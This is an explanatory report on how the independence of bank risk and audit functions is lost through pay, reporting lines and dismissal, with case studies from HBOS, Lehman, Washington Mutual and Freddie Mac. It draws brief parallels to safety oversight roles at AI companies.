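# Independence, Incentives and Capture of Internal Risk Functions: Lessons from Banks for AI Companies

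## What is an internal risk function, and what makes it independent?

An internal risk function is the group of employees who set limits on the risks a company takes, measure those risks and challenge the people taking them, without running the business themselves. In a bank, its head is the chief risk officer, or CRO. The risk function works alongside compliance staff, who check that the bank follows the law and its own rules, and internal auditors, who tell the board of directors whether everyone else's controls work, including the risk function's. These three groups are the bank's control functions.

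All of these people are paid by the company they check. An executive whose plans they oppose may influence their bonuses, their budget and whether they keep their jobs. Supervisors, the public authorities that oversee banks, have tried for years to limit that influence. AI companies now face a similar problem, because the people who judge whether a model is safe to release work for the company that wants to release it.

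### One loan, from the lender to the board

Suppose a bank's property team wants to lend £80 million to a developer for an office block that has no tenants yet. The loan would earn good fees, and the team's bonuses depend on how much it lends. The team has to judge whether the developer can repay, and is accountable for the loan afterwards. But if the loan goes bad in four years, whoever arranged it may have collected several bonuses and left.

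The proposal goes next to the risk function. Its staff work from the bank's risk appetite, which is the amount and kinds of risk the board has decided in advance to accept. The CRO turns this into limits for each line of business. If the limit for empty office buildings is £500 million and the bank has already lent £450 million, the new loan would take it £30 million over. The risk officer can ask for a smaller loan or more collateral, or can object to the loan. The Basel Committee's *Basel Consolidated Guidelines* (2026) say that if the bank decides to exceed the limit anyway, the risk function should report the exception to the board and keep monitoring the loan. The Committee is an international body of central banks and supervisors. Its guidelines are not law, and each country applies them as it sees fit.

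Internal audit has no vote on the loan. Months later, an auditor may review the file along with a sample of others and check whether the lenders valued the building properly, the risk officer used a sound method, and news of the breach reached the board. Directors need this separate assessment because most of them work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. According to *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023), the CRO reports how much risk the company is running, and the head of internal audit tells the board how far it can trust that report. The board can then accept the loan, tell the bank to sell part of it, or change the limit.

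Risk professionals call this arrangement the three lines model. The business is the first line, risk and compliance are the second, and internal audit is the third. The model became popular after the 2007–2008 financial crisis. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) cites a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, in which 88% of respondents, and 96% of those at financial institutions, reported using the model. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk.

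The second line is the hardest to define. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, revised its account of the model in July 2026, according to its *Statements of Position* page. Under the new text, the second line provides "specialized expertise, support, monitoring, and challenge". Marks objects in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function* that the finance department, the IT quality team and even a production supervisor could meet that description.

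The IIA and the Basel Committee also disagree about what the second line should be independent of. The IIA's model places it inside management, and the Chartered IIA's *New lines* states plainly that nobody can be independent of management while holding first- or second-line duties. The Basel Committee describes all three control functions as having a responsibility independent from management. These positions differ less in practice than in wording. A risk officer needs independence from the lending team and a way to reach the board when senior executives side with the lenders, while an auditor needs independence from all of management, including the CRO.

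### Independence, objectivity and capture

The glossary of the IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) defines independence as "freedom from conditions that may impair the ability" of internal audit to do its work without bias, and objectivity as "an unbiased mental attitude". Independence therefore belongs to a function and depends on its place in the company, while objectivity belongs to a person. The IIA wrote for auditors, but the idea extends easily to risk staff. A control function is independent when the people it oversees do not control its findings, pay, resources or survival.

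Independence and objectivity can each exist without the other. An auditor who reports to the board, has a secure budget and fears nobody is independent, but she may well not be objective if she reviews a method for valuing office buildings that she helped the bank design before she moved to audit. The IIA calls this problem self-review bias, and it presumes that an auditor's objectivity is impaired for any activity she was responsible for in the previous 12 months. A risk officer whose bonus is decided by the head of property lending is not independent, but he is objective if he still writes that the £80 million loan breaches the limit and that the building will be hard to let. The bank gets his honest opinion only as long as he is willing to risk his bonus.

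A board wants both of them to be objective. Objectivity is a state of mind, which a board or supervisor cannot inspect. They can inspect a reporting line or a pay policy, so independence gets most of the attention.

Capture occurs when a control function comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. The term comes from the study of public regulators that end up serving the industries they regulate. Schuett counts capture by senior management among the main limits of internal audit. Capture is easier to allege than to demonstrate, because outsiders can mistake several more innocent things for it.

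Suppose the bank made the loan and the developer went bankrupt. The risk officer may have approved it because he lacked the skill to notice that the valuation was two years old. Lack of skill is a common criticism of second-line staff, which Schuett takes from a 2015 critique of the three lines model by Arndorfer and Minto. He may instead have had doubts, but changed his mind for a good reason when the lenders showed him new rental figures. Or he may have objected, and the directors read his objection and decided that the return justified the risk.

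That last possibility matters because a bank exists to take risks. Stulz, a finance professor at Ohio State University, points out that more risk can let a bank make valuable investments but can also destroy value by bringing the bank closer to distress. A risk function that blocked every doubtful loan would be doing its job badly. Stulz (2008) argues in *Risk Management Failures* that a large loss does not prove that risk management failed, since large losses can happen even when risk management is flawless. In a 2022 version of the paper, Stulz separates flawed assessments by risk managers from corporate decisions that lost money but were reasonable at the time. The IIA's rule for auditors follows the same logic. A head of audit who thinks management has accepted too much risk must raise it with senior management and, if that fails, with the board. The board then decides what to do, and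 it can overrule a control function without capturing it.

A single bad loan will seldom show whether the reviewers were incompetent, captured or honestly persuaded, or whether the board knowingly accepted the risk, but a pattern of decisions might. Incompetent reviewers should make mistakes in both directions, blocking some good loans as well as passing bad ones, whereas a captured function's mistakes favour the business. If reviewers honestly changed their minds, the file should contain their reason. Board decisions are harder to classify, because they are informed only if the risk officer's full view reached the directors. If somebody softened the officer's paper before the directors saw it, the minutes will still show an informed board accepting a risk, even though the capture had already happened.

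### How a function loses its independence

A risk function can lose its independence without a bribe or an explicit order. The main routes are pay, the reporting line, second roles, closeness to the business, career prospects and the threat of removal.

Pay is the most obvious influence on a risk officer's independence. If his bonus rises with lending profits, objecting to profitable loans costs him money. The Basel Committee therefore asks banks to set the pay of control staff independently of any business line they oversee, and to judge them mainly on whether they meet their own objectives. The IIA warns against rating auditors chiefly on feedback from the managers they audit, or on the revenue growth of the unit under review. It also warns against rating them on the number of problems they find, which would push them to report too many.

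Reporting lines are either functional or administrative. A function reports functionally to whoever approves its mandate, plan and budget and the hiring, pay and dismissal of its head, and administratively to whoever manages it day to day. The IIA wants the head of audit to report functionally to the board, and regards reporting administratively to the chief executive as leading practice. Its example of a bad arrangement is a head of audit who reports to the chief financial officer and has to audit the treasury department, which that officer runs.

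Giving a chief risk officer (CRO) a second role, known as "dual-hatting", gives one person conflicting duties. A chief financial officer who was also CRO would have to challenge her own plans. The Basel Committee says that CROs should not hold a second role, but it makes an exception for small banks that cannot afford separate people, provided the two roles are compatible.

Working closely with the business can weaken a risk officer's independence even without a conflict of interest. A risk officer who has sat among the property lenders for three years hears their reasoning every day and rarely hears anyone else's. In their critique, Arndorfer and Minto also argue that second-line staff who work too closely with profit-seeking colleagues can adopt their attitude to risk.

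A risk officer may also want a job in the business he oversees, and he knows that the head of lending will remember if he holds up a loan. The rules cover this less well. The Basel Committee's guidance on staff who move between risk and business roles stops them from overseeing activities they used to run, and the IIA's 12-month presumption also concerns past responsibilities. Neither rule covers the job that someone hopes to get next.

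The possibility of dismissal underlies all of this. The British bank HBOS dismissed its head of regulatory risk in 2004. The Basel Committee wants the board or its risk committee to approve any removal of a CRO, and the bank to announce it publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. Such rules make a CRO's dismissal more visible, but they do less to protect the junior risk officer on the property loan, whose departure nobody has to announce.

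Executives can weaken a risk function without dismissing the risk officer. They can cut its budget until it can no longer do its work, delay the documents it asks for, or keep it away from the people who know the answers. The IIA lists all of these as interference or undue limitation. Executives can also leave the function out of meetings. If the lenders agree terms with a developer before the risk officer hears about the loan, he gets the file on the day the developer expects an answer, and objecting would mean breaking the lenders' promise. Schuett reports a related criticism, that the second line may not realise it sees only what the first line chooses to show it. These methods work even on a risk officer of perfect integrity, because his honest opinion can still be based on a file that leaves out important facts.

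### The price of distance

The natural remedy is to move the risk function further from the business, and some ways of doing this have almost no downside. Taking the bonus decision away from the head of lending does not make the risk officer any less informed, and neither does adding a reporting line to the board or a rule on dismissal.

Closeness to the lenders is different, because it is also how the risk officer learns about loans. If he sits with them, he hears about the developer's late payments to its builders months before they appear in any accounts. He can also influence the loan while its terms are still open, and lenders are more likely to listen to a person they know. A risk officer on another floor judges the loan more impartially, but with worse information that often reaches him later.

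The Basel Committee accepts that risk managers commonly work closely with business units, but asks that they be "sufficiently independent" of them and stay out of revenue generation. It sees benefits in rotating staff between business and risk roles, since risk managers come to understand the business and gain standing in it. In the Committee's view, sitting on the credit committee, which approves loans, gives the CRO more information, but the CRO may later have to criticise a loan that he or she helped to approve. Some banks let the CRO veto loans but not vote to approve them, which keeps the CRO involved without making the approval partly the CRO's own decision.

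Auditors have recently argued for less distance from the rest of the organisation. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) says independence "does not mean complete isolation" and cites a survey in which 80% of audit and risk professionals said the duties audit shared with the second line did not threaten its independence. IIA-Australia's *Connecting the dots* (2026) reports a warning from leaders in the profession that too much emphasis on independence has sometimes led audit functions to isolate themselves. The warning is plausible, but the survey is weaker evidence because it asked people whether their own arrangements compromised them, and someone who has slowly absorbed the lenders' view of risk is unlikely to notice.

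Marks goes further and treats risk management as a way to help managers decide which risks to take. On that view, most distance between risk staff and managers is wasteful. The view suits a manager who wants the right answer and will bear the loss if the answer is wrong. But the property team in the example gets its bonus for lending, and somebody else may bear the loss.

### The corresponding roles at AI companies

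AI companies have people in comparable positions under other names. OpenAI set up a Preparedness team to manage catastrophic risks from its most advanced models, and later a Safety Advisory Group drawn from across the company. Google DeepMind has a Responsibility and Safety Council. Anthropic created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. These roles match those in banks only loosely, partly because the people who test a model during training are often the people who built it, as Schuett notes. From public information, he found no sign that the leading developers had a CRO, a board risk committee or an internal audit function of their own, and he proposed that they start with internal audit.

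## How were risk officers sidelined or dismissed at banks before 2008?

In the four years before the financial crisis peaked in September 2008, executives at HBOS, Lehman Brothers, Washington Mutual and Freddie Mac each removed the head of a risk function. By the end of October 2008, all four had collapsed or needed a rescue. Investigators then obtained emails and questioned the people involved, so the public knows far more about these removals than about most others.

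### Paul Moore's warnings at HBOS

Halifax, a mortgage lender, merged with Bank of Scotland in 2001 to form HBOS. Paul Moore, a barrister and former partner at the accountancy firm KPMG, joined the new bank soon afterwards. As head of group regulatory risk, he led the team that checked whether HBOS's divisions obeyed the rules of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which then supervised British banks. He reported to the finance director, Mike Ellis.

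*The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), by the FCA and PRA, the two regulators that replaced the FSA, is the fullest account of the bank's collapse. According to the report, in January 2004 the FSA raised the amount of capital HBOS had to hold against losses, and a senior FSA official told the chief executive, James Crosby, that the bank was "an outlier" with inadequate controls.

Moore's team then reviewed selling in the retail division and concluded that the sales culture had got out of control. His account of what happened next comes from his 2009 memorandum to Parliament, which van Deventer reprinted in *A Case Study in Risk Management Failure* (2009). Moore says he told the board in July 2004 to consider how much sales growth the division could achieve "without putting customers and colleagues at risk". The company secretary left this out of the minutes. When Moore complained, Ellis replied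 that minutes were not a verbatim record, that he thought these were fine, and that Moore could take it up with the company secretary.

Later, the full version of the team's report was missing from the papers for the audit committee, the directors who oversaw HBOS's controls, so Moore sent it round himself. Ellis objected that the directors had already had the appendices and that a late paper made it look as if "we're making an issue of it when we're not". Moore says he was making an issue of it, and that the committee's chairman thanked him and said he now understood how serious the problems were.

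Moore also suggested to the audit committee that someone in his job should have a direct line to the non-executive directors, in case he had to criticise the executives. By Moore's account, Ellis reprimanded him for it. Ellis may have had honest reasons each time, and only Moore's version of some of these exchanges is public. But the arrangement was poor whatever Ellis intended, because Moore had to reach the directors through an executive who could decide that a problem was not worth their time.

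### The dismissal

On 25 October 2004, Ellis told the FSA in confidence that HBOS would create a more senior post, group risk director, and give it to Jo Dawson. Moore would report to her. On 8 November, HBOS told Moore he was redundant. The FCA and PRA's chronology does not explain why the plan changed.

Crosby told the FSA on 10 November that Moore had agreed to leave. Moore denies that he left voluntarily. In an interview with the Sunday Herald, Moore quoted a memo dated 23 November in which Crosby wrote that "the decision is mine and mine alone". When he made the decision, Crosby had been on the FSA's board for 11 months while running one of the largest banks it supervised, according to The Independent. The FCA and PRA found no evidence that he used his seat to influence how the FSA treated HBOS.

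Dawson's background was in sales. FSA supervisors worried that she would be overseeing an area she used to run, and put her approval on hold. Crosby assured them that she had every reason to succeed, since she could use the job as "a launch pad for a more senior role". HBOS had earlier paid a head-hunter to look for outside candidates. The FCA and PRA cite evidence that it chose an internal candidate, largely to save money, after the FSA had accepted a favourable review of the bank's risk management by the accountancy firm PwC.

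Moore and his solicitor took his complaint to the FSA on 20 December, and Moore sued HBOS under whistleblower protection law. The bank settled in mid-2005. Moore describes the damages as substantial and says the terms barred him from speaking about the case. The payment does not prove his claim, because companies settle for many reasons, including the cost and publicity of a trial.

### KPMG's review and Crosby's account

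HBOS asked KPMG to investigate Moore's allegations. KPMG interviewed 28 people and reported in April 2005. It credited Moore with strengthening his team, but found that his relationships with the retail division and others had deteriorated during 2004. It called these relationships "a key factor in him being asked to leave the Group". KPMG saw no evidence that HBOS had dismissed Moore for doing his job too well, or that Dawson was unfit for her role.

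KPMG was a strange choice because it was HBOS's auditor and Moore's former employer, and one of the two partners on the review had once worked in the same team as Moore. The FCA and PRA called the appointment "inappropriate even by the standards of the time", but they thought the review itself was comprehensive. Moore told them that he had not objected to KPMG at the outset. Crosby complained to KPMG that it had interviewed "far too many people for far too long". Moore, however, complains that it failed to interview key witnesses.

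A bigger difficulty is interpreting the bad relationships, because a compliance head who tells a sales division that its controls are inadequate will probably fall out with it, whether he is tactless or simply doing his job. KPMG also relied on the non-executive directors, telling the FSA that they were so outspoken against Moore that the case against him was "largely incontestable". Yet Moore's memorandum quotes the audit committee's chairman, himself a non-executive, as writing that the feedback on Moore and his team was "obviously very positive". The chairman wrote this on 30 November 2004, three weeks after HBOS had told Moore to go. He may have been being polite, or he may have disagreed with his colleagues.

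The dispute became public after HBOS failed, when Moore's allegations came before the House of Commons Treasury Committee on 10 February 2009. Crosby, who had left HBOS in 2006 and was now deputy chairman of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), resigned from the FSA's board the next day (FSA, 2009). In his resignation statement, printed in MPA's *Crosby quits the FSA*, he said he had asked Moore to leave as part of a restructuring that elevated the risk function so that it reported directly to the chief executive. He also said an independent investigation had found "no merit" in the allegations. In 2012 he told a parliamentary commission that Moore's post had become redundant and that HBOS had not removed him for challenging the bank.

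Some of this is correct, since the risk function did gain a more senior head and a more direct reporting line to the top. But KPMG's review was too narrow to support "no merit". The Financial Services Authority (2009) pointed out the day after Crosby resigned that the review concerned Dawson's fitness for the post and did not extend to HBOS's wider system of risk control. Moore also objects that a bank cannot make his post redundant when the regulator requires somebody to hold it. The duty did continue, but a company can combine a required duty with another job, and HBOS gave this one to Dawson.

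### What happened to HBOS's risk function afterwards

KPMG had reasonably argued that a group risk director did not need technical expertise if the people under her had it, but this depended on those people staying. Ellis had retired in October 2004. Angela Smith, who ran financial and operational risk and had also been a candidate for Dawson's job, told the FSA in March 2005 that proactive risk management "was not an HBOS thing" and that the board had deliberately kept the function short of resources. FSA staff noted that losing out to Dawson might explain her tone. They kept questioning HBOS about its risk function but did not investigate further, and Smith left later that year.

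Dawson moved to a bigger job after about a year. Her successor lasted 18 months, and neither he nor the man who followed him had a background in risk. Dawson told the parliamentary commission that the role had no veto over any decision and "was not an authority, it was an influence". When the corporate division's lending to a sector reached its limit, the committee in charge typically raised the limit without giving enough thought to the extra risk. The FCA and PRA found no evidence that the board objected.

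In December 2004, Moore's last month, the FSA cut HBOS's capital requirement back to its former level and told the bank that it would rely heavily on group risk and internal audit because of its "confidence in the calibre and expertise of these functions". Within a year the three most senior people responsible for risk had left, but the FSA was still relying on its earlier assessment.

The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in *An accident waiting to happen* (2013) that the weaknesses of HBOS's group risk function were "a matter of design, not accident", and held Crosby, his successor Andy Hornby and the chairman, Lord Stevenson, responsible. It estimated that from 2008 to 2011 the corporate division lost about £25 billion on loans to customers, a fifth of its loan book. The businesses in Ireland and Australia lost £14.5 billion, and the treasury division, which managed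 the bank's funding and investments, lost £7.2 billion. Together these losses would have made HBOS insolvent without a rescue.

None of the three was the retail division, the one Moore had criticised. In December 2004 he told the FSA that he had good relations with all the other divisions. So Moore did not lose his job for foreseeing the losses that destroyed HBOS, though his broader complaint, that the bank was growing faster than its controls could handle, did turn out to apply to the whole bank. His departure probably mattered most because it began the loss of experienced risk staff, just before the corporate division made many of its worst loans.

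### Lehman Brothers

Lehman, a New York investment bank, calculated how much it could lose and still make a minimum profit, called this amount its risk appetite, and checked every day whether its positions were within it. Anton Valukas, the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, testified that Lehman had described its company-wide limit to its regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, as a "binding constraint on its risk-taking" (House Financial Services Committee, 2010). He also testified that in 2006 and 2007 the risk function reported to the head of a business line instead of directly to senior management.

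Valukas's report found that Lehman "repeatedly exceeded its own internal risk limits and controls" (quoted in CNNMoney, 2010). Lehman responded by raising the limits, according to Courthouse News' account of his testimony.

Madelyn Antoncic was Lehman's chief risk officer until 2007, when the bank moved her to another post and replaced her with Christopher O'Meara, its chief financial officer. Lehman's collapse the following year made her a well-known example of a sidelined risk officer. Her move is weaker evidence than Moore's dismissal, because executives change jobs and a chief financial officer knows a lot about a bank's positions. But O'Meara was now supposed to challenge the risks behind the results he had been presenting to investors.

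A bank with more capital than last year can afford to lose more, so its board may sensibly decide in advance to raise a risk limit. But a limit doesn't restrain risk if the bank raises it each time the business exceeds it. The breaches disappear from the reports, and directors who see only that the bank is within its limits learn very little. The *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010) found no good basis for suing Lehman's officers over their decisions to exceed and raise limits, because American law protects honest business judgements even when they turn out badly. Lehman's executives were legally entitled to exceed the limits, but doing so was inconsistent with what Lehman had told its regulator.

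### Washington Mutual

Washington Mutual (WaMu), a large American savings bank, moved heavily into subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with poor credit records, because they were more profitable. A Senate committee found that WaMu made eight times as much from selling a subprime loan to investors as from selling an ordinary fixed-rate one, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Former WaMu risk officers say warnings were ignored*.

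James Vanasek became WaMu's chief credit officer in 1999 and was later its first chief risk officer. At a 2004 retreat for thousands of managers, he spoke after someone who had rallied them with the bank's advertising slogan, "The Power of Yes". Vanasek told them it needed to be balanced with "The Wisdom of No". He later testified that colleagues had warned him he was risking his career by voicing his concerns, Courthouse News reported. He lost the argument but kept his job, and told the Senate that he retired in December 2005 after 38 years in banking (Vanasek 2010, *Statement of James G. Vanasek*).

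WaMu replaced him with Ronald Cathcart, who had worked in risk management for more than twenty years at three other banks, according to the *Statement of Ronald J. Cathcart* (2010). But Cathcart did not have sole authority over all his staff. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' 2011 report, describes a double reporting structure in which risk managers in the lending divisions answered both to Cathcart and to the head of the division they were checking.

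Cathcart testified that as the housing market fell in late 2007 and early 2008, he was "increasingly excluded from senior executive meetings" and from meetings with financial advisers about WaMu's response to the crisis. He said that he was "fully isolated" by January and that the chief executive, Kerry Killinger, fired him a few months later, as KPBS (2010) reported. The board dismissed Killinger on 8 September 2008, and the bank failed two weeks later, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*.

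As part of his defence, Killinger told senators it was "unfair" that the government had seized WaMu while bailing out better-connected banks. His former president, Steve Rotella, said the executives had worked hard to reduce the risks right up to the seizure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WaMu executives testify before Senate, defend their job performance*. Neither argument explains why Killinger would exclude the chief risk officer from meetings about a crisis. Cathcart and Vanasek also had reputations to protect, since they had run risk management at a bank that failed. But WaMu's former head of internal audit, Randy Melby, confirmed much of what the Senate committee had found, which makes their accounts more credible.

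### Freddie Mac

Freddie Mac, which the US government set up to buy mortgages from lenders, is not a bank, but its chief risk officer had the same job as a bank's. In 2004 David Andrukonis, who held that post, emailed the chief executive, Richard Syron, urging him to stop "as soon as practicable" buying loans that required no proof of income or assets. The House Oversight Committee quoted the email in 2008 in *Committee Holds Hearing on Collapse of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac*. Freddie Mac dismissed Andrukonis in 2005.

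In August 2008 the *New York Times* reported Andrukonis's recollection that he had warned Syron in person in mid-2004, and described a memorandum about the bad loans. In its first public response, a press release that Econlib (2008) reproduced, Freddie Mac said it could not confirm that the memorandum existed and did not believe Syron had seen it. It also complained that the newspaper had portrayed Andrukonis as leaving amicably to become a schoolteacher, when the company had dismissed him. That December the House committee produced the email. It may not be the document that Freddie Mac was disputing, but it shows that Andrukonis warned Syron in writing at the time.

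It does not establish why Andrukonis lost his job. Syron told the committee that Freddie Mac had dismissed him "for a variety of reasons", according to The Washington Times (2008). Syron's broader defence, in *Statement of Richard F. Syron* (2008), was that the law confined Freddie Mac to home mortgages, so it could not avoid the only nationwide fall in house prices since the Great Depression. That explains why Freddie Mac would have lost money in any case, but not why it bought loans without checking the borrowers' incomes, the practice Andrukonis had objected to.

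### How closely do the cases match?

The public record does not show the whole sequence that people often piece together from these cases at any one of the four companies. In that sequence, executives stop inviting the risk officer to important meetings, raise the limits when the business reaches them, bring in a replacement from finance or the business, and remove the risk officer.

Cathcart is the clear example of a risk officer excluded from meetings. Moore attended them but complained about how his papers and remarks were handled. HBOS and Lehman both raised limits repeatedly, and both gave the senior risk job to someone from outside risk management, from sales at HBOS and from finance at Lehman. WaMu chose a career risk manager and then ignored him. The four cases have only the officers' departures in common, and Vanasek's looks like an ordinary retirement.

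The order of events is also doubtful. At HBOS, the FCA and PRA's evidence of rising limits comes from the years after Moore left. That suggests instead that executives first lose or remove the people who would object, and limits then rise because nobody with enough standing defends them. Exclusion from meetings may also make a dismissal easier to justify. A risk officer who has missed three months of crisis meetings will seem badly informed, and the chief executive can then truthfully say that colleagues have lost confidence in the officer.

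### Survivors and hindsight

These four cases became famous because the companies failed. A bank that fired its risk officer and then prospered would be unlikely to face a parliamentary inquiry. If eight of ten failed banks had forced out a risk officer, but so had eighty of a hundred surviving banks, the rate would be the same in both groups and dismissals would not be linked to failure. Studies that compare large numbers of banks can deal with this problem in a way that case histories cannot.

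Warnings also look stronger in hindsight. In the words Moore wanted minuted in 2004, he asked the board to think carefully about retail sales growth. In 2009 he wrote that he had told HBOS it was "a serious risk to financial stability". The surviving text from 2004 is much milder, though he may well have said both, and the FSA recorded that he also made allegations about the bank's overall risk framework. Hindsight can mislead about risk officers in general, because their job is to warn about things that mostly do not happen. A fair test of Andrukonis or Vanasek would count all their warnings, including the ones that came to nothing.

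Some companies did listen to their risk officers. In March 2008 the Senior Supervisors Group, a group of bank supervisors from the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Switzerland, published *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence*. The report compared how large financial companies had coped with the market turmoil of late 2007. The companies that did best shared information more effectively across the organisation, valued their holdings more rigorously, and had "informative and responsive" risk management, according to the Hedge Fund Law Report's *Senior Supervisors Group Issues Observations on Risk Management Practices*.

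The supervisors' study avoids the worst of the selection problem because it included companies that had done well and came out six months before Lehman collapsed. It is still weak evidence. It covered just 11 institutions, as The CFO noted in *Stress test*, and the supervisors already knew which ones had lost money when they assessed each one's practices. They also did not isolate the effect of an independent risk officer. A company whose managers share information well is probably well run in other ways, and good information can reach the top even if no one has special protection from dismissal.

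HBOS's retail and corporate divisions had the same chief executive, board and supervisor. The last of the bank's three group risk directors said his function challenged the retail division much more effectively than the corporate one, and the corporate division lost a fifth of its loan book. This is consistent with challenge preventing losses, but the two divisions also made very different loans. Retail lent to huge numbers of people and had years of data on how they repaid. In June 2007 the corporate division had ten exposures of more than £1 billion each, the largest being £2.3 billion.

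## How does pay tied to business results affect risk and audit staff?

A bonus tied to business results can reward a risk officer for agreeing with executives, who then have little need to dismiss her. At Washington Mutual, subprime loans were the most profitable to sell and most needed questioning, so a risk officer with a share of the lending profits would have gained the most from them.

### A bonus that rewards approval

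A hypothetical risk officer oversees a business that makes a $200 million profit a year. Her bonus is normally $300,000 and rises and falls in proportion to that profit. The business proposes a deal that would add $20 million, or 10%, to this year's profit but has a 5% chance of later losing $600 million. If that happens, the bank will cancel $300,000 in pay held back from her earlier bonuses.

If she blocks the deal, she gives up $30,000 for certain. If she approves it, her expected cost is 5% of $300,000, or $15,000. On average she is $15,000 better off approving, and approving remains better for her as long as the chance of a loss is below 10%.

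The bank, however, should turn the deal down, because it would earn $20 million and lose an average of $30 million. The deal is worthwhile for the bank only if the chance of a loss is below about 3.3%. Between 3.3% and 10%, the officer profits on average while the bank loses money, because she can lose only her deferred pay, which is tiny compared with what the bank can lose.

In practice nobody knows that the chance is 5%. The officer has to estimate it from assumptions about things like future rents or interest rates. If her first estimate is 12%, a slightly more hopeful assumption might lower it to 8%, and she may sincerely believe the second figure. The calculation also leaves out her reputation. An officer who fears being blamed for a $600 million loss will be more careful than the calculation suggests, while one who expects to need the head of the business as an ally may be less careful.

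Suppose the bank instead pays her the $300,000 for meeting control objectives, such as reviewing deals on time, using sound methods and reporting every breach of a limit. Blocking the deal no longer costs her anything. But if the bank would still cancel her deferred pay whenever a deal went wrong, approving would cost her $15,000 on average, and she would earn the most by blocking every deal that carried any risk.

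To make her pay neutral, the bank also has to change its reasons for cancelling it. She should lose the money if she reviewed the deal carelessly or hid what she found, and keep it if she did the work properly and the deal failed anyway. This follows from Stulz's point that a large loss doesn't prove that risk management failed. Such a rule is harder to administer, because someone must judge her work years later, when everyone knows how the deal turned out.

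### Changing the parts of the package

The bank could link her bonus to its total profit instead of the profit of the business she checks. If that business earns a fifth of the total, the deal raises the bank's profit by 2% and her bonus by $6,000. Her expected loss from approving the deal is $15,000, so she would now lose by approving it unless the chance of a loss were below 2%. A company-wide bonus therefore distorts her view of a single deal much less. It helps less with a chief risk officer, who judges the bank's largest deals and its overall rate of growth, because those affect total profit.

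Raising the fixed share of her pay instead reduces her gain from approving the deal. Suppose the bank cuts her bonus to $60,000, reduces the deferred pay at risk to the same amount, and gives her the rest as salary. Approving the deal now brings her $6,000 at an expected cost of $3,000. She still gains on average by approving until the chance of a loss reaches 10%, as before. But her average gain has fallen from $15,000 to $3,000, and a conscientious person will find the smaller amount much easier to give up.

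Who sets a risk officer's pay also matters, even if the formula ignores profit. A head of lending who scores her on "working well with colleagues" can cut her bonus for refusing a deal without mentioning the deal.

Deferral means the bank holds back part of a bonus for several years. If losses appear in that time, the bank can reduce or cancel the unpaid part, which bankers call malus. Clawback usually means recovering money the bank has already paid, which is harder because the employee may have spent it or may go to court. Without malus or clawback, the officer in the example would gain $30,000 by approving the deal and have nothing to lose, however dangerous the deal was.

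Paying a risk officer or auditor in company stock gives her a stake in the company's future as well as in this year's profit. But share prices often rise on news of growth and fall on news of trouble, and she may have to report some of that trouble. If she holds $2 million of stock and her findings would lower the price by 5%, reporting them costs her $100,000. AI safety staff who own equity in their employers can face the same conflict.

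### What regulators ask of banks

The Financial Stability Forum, a group of national financial authorities, published the main international rules, *FSF Principles for Sound Compensation Practices*, in April 2009. The third principle is that banks should pay financial and risk control staff independently of the business areas they oversee, and at a level "commensurate with their key role in the firm". The Forum added that front-line staff should have no influence on this pay.

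Banks use risk staff's measurements to adjust other employees' bonuses, so that two traders with equal profits but unequal risks do not earn the same. A trader therefore has a personal interest in the risk officer's estimate. If the officer's own pay also depends heavily on short-term results, they both benefit from a low estimate of the risk.

The Forum's successor, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), issued more detailed standards that September. The FSB (2009) asked banks to set risk and compliance employees' pay independently of other business areas and high enough to attract qualified and experienced people. It also asked banks to base these employees' performance measures "principally on the achievement of the objectives of their functions", so bonuses could still depend partly on company profit.

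The FSB wrote separate standards for senior executives and other employees whose actions materially affect the bank's risks. A substantial part of these employees' pay should vary with individual, business-unit and company-wide performance. Banks should defer about 40 to 60% of this variable pay, and more than 60% for the most senior, for at least three years. More than half of variable pay should be in shares or similar instruments, and employees should have to hold the shares for a time.

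A chief risk officer is both a senior executive and a member of the risk function, and the FSB did not explain how to combine the two sets of standards. Following the executive standards would give the officer a large bonus linked partly to the company's results, which the standard for risk staff is meant to limit. The three-year minimum deferral is also short for some kinds of lending. If the empty office block from the first section bankrupted its developer after four years, the minimum period would already have ended.

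European Union law is more specific about the size of bonuses. *Directive 2013/36/EU* (2013) requires banks to have pay policies that promote sound risk management. The European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on sound remuneration policies under CRD* (2021) explain how to apply this requirement, with a separate section on pay in control functions and separate performance criteria for staff in those functions.

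The strictest requirements cover "identified staff", the people whose work materially affects a bank's risks, including some in control functions. Their variable pay may not exceed 100% of fixed pay, or 200% if shareholders approve. As the example showed, this cap reduces the temptation but does not remove it if the bonus still depends on the business's profits. The EBA also describes exemptions from the rules on deferring variable pay and paying it in shares, for smaller banks and for staff whose variable pay is no more than €50,000. Many junior risk officers probably receive less than that.

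### The unfinished American rule

American banking agencies issued joint guidance on incentive pay in 2010, and Congress called for firmer rules the same year. Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the law that overhauled US financial regulation after the crisis, requires six agencies to jointly prohibit incentive pay that encourages inappropriate risks at institutions with at least $1 billion in assets. The agencies must also make these institutions disclose information about their pay arrangements. The deadline was 21 April 2011.

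The agencies published a proposal that month and a revised one five years later, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s *Incentive-Based Compensation Arrangements* (2016), but finalized neither. In May 2024 the OCC (2024), which supervises national banks, announced another attempt with other agencies, but the Federal Reserve and the SEC did not take part. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2024), the chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation said the proposal would not advance unless all six agencies signed on.

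They have not done so. The Advisors' Blog post *Reg Flex Agenda* (2025) reported in September that the SEC had moved the rule to its long-term agenda. In December 2025 the SEC told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that it could not act alone and considered no further action necessary. By March 2026, almost fifteen years after the deadline, none of the other five agencies had reported a new joint proposal, according to updates to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2025). Agency leaders disagree about whether the rule should set broad principles or specific requirements.

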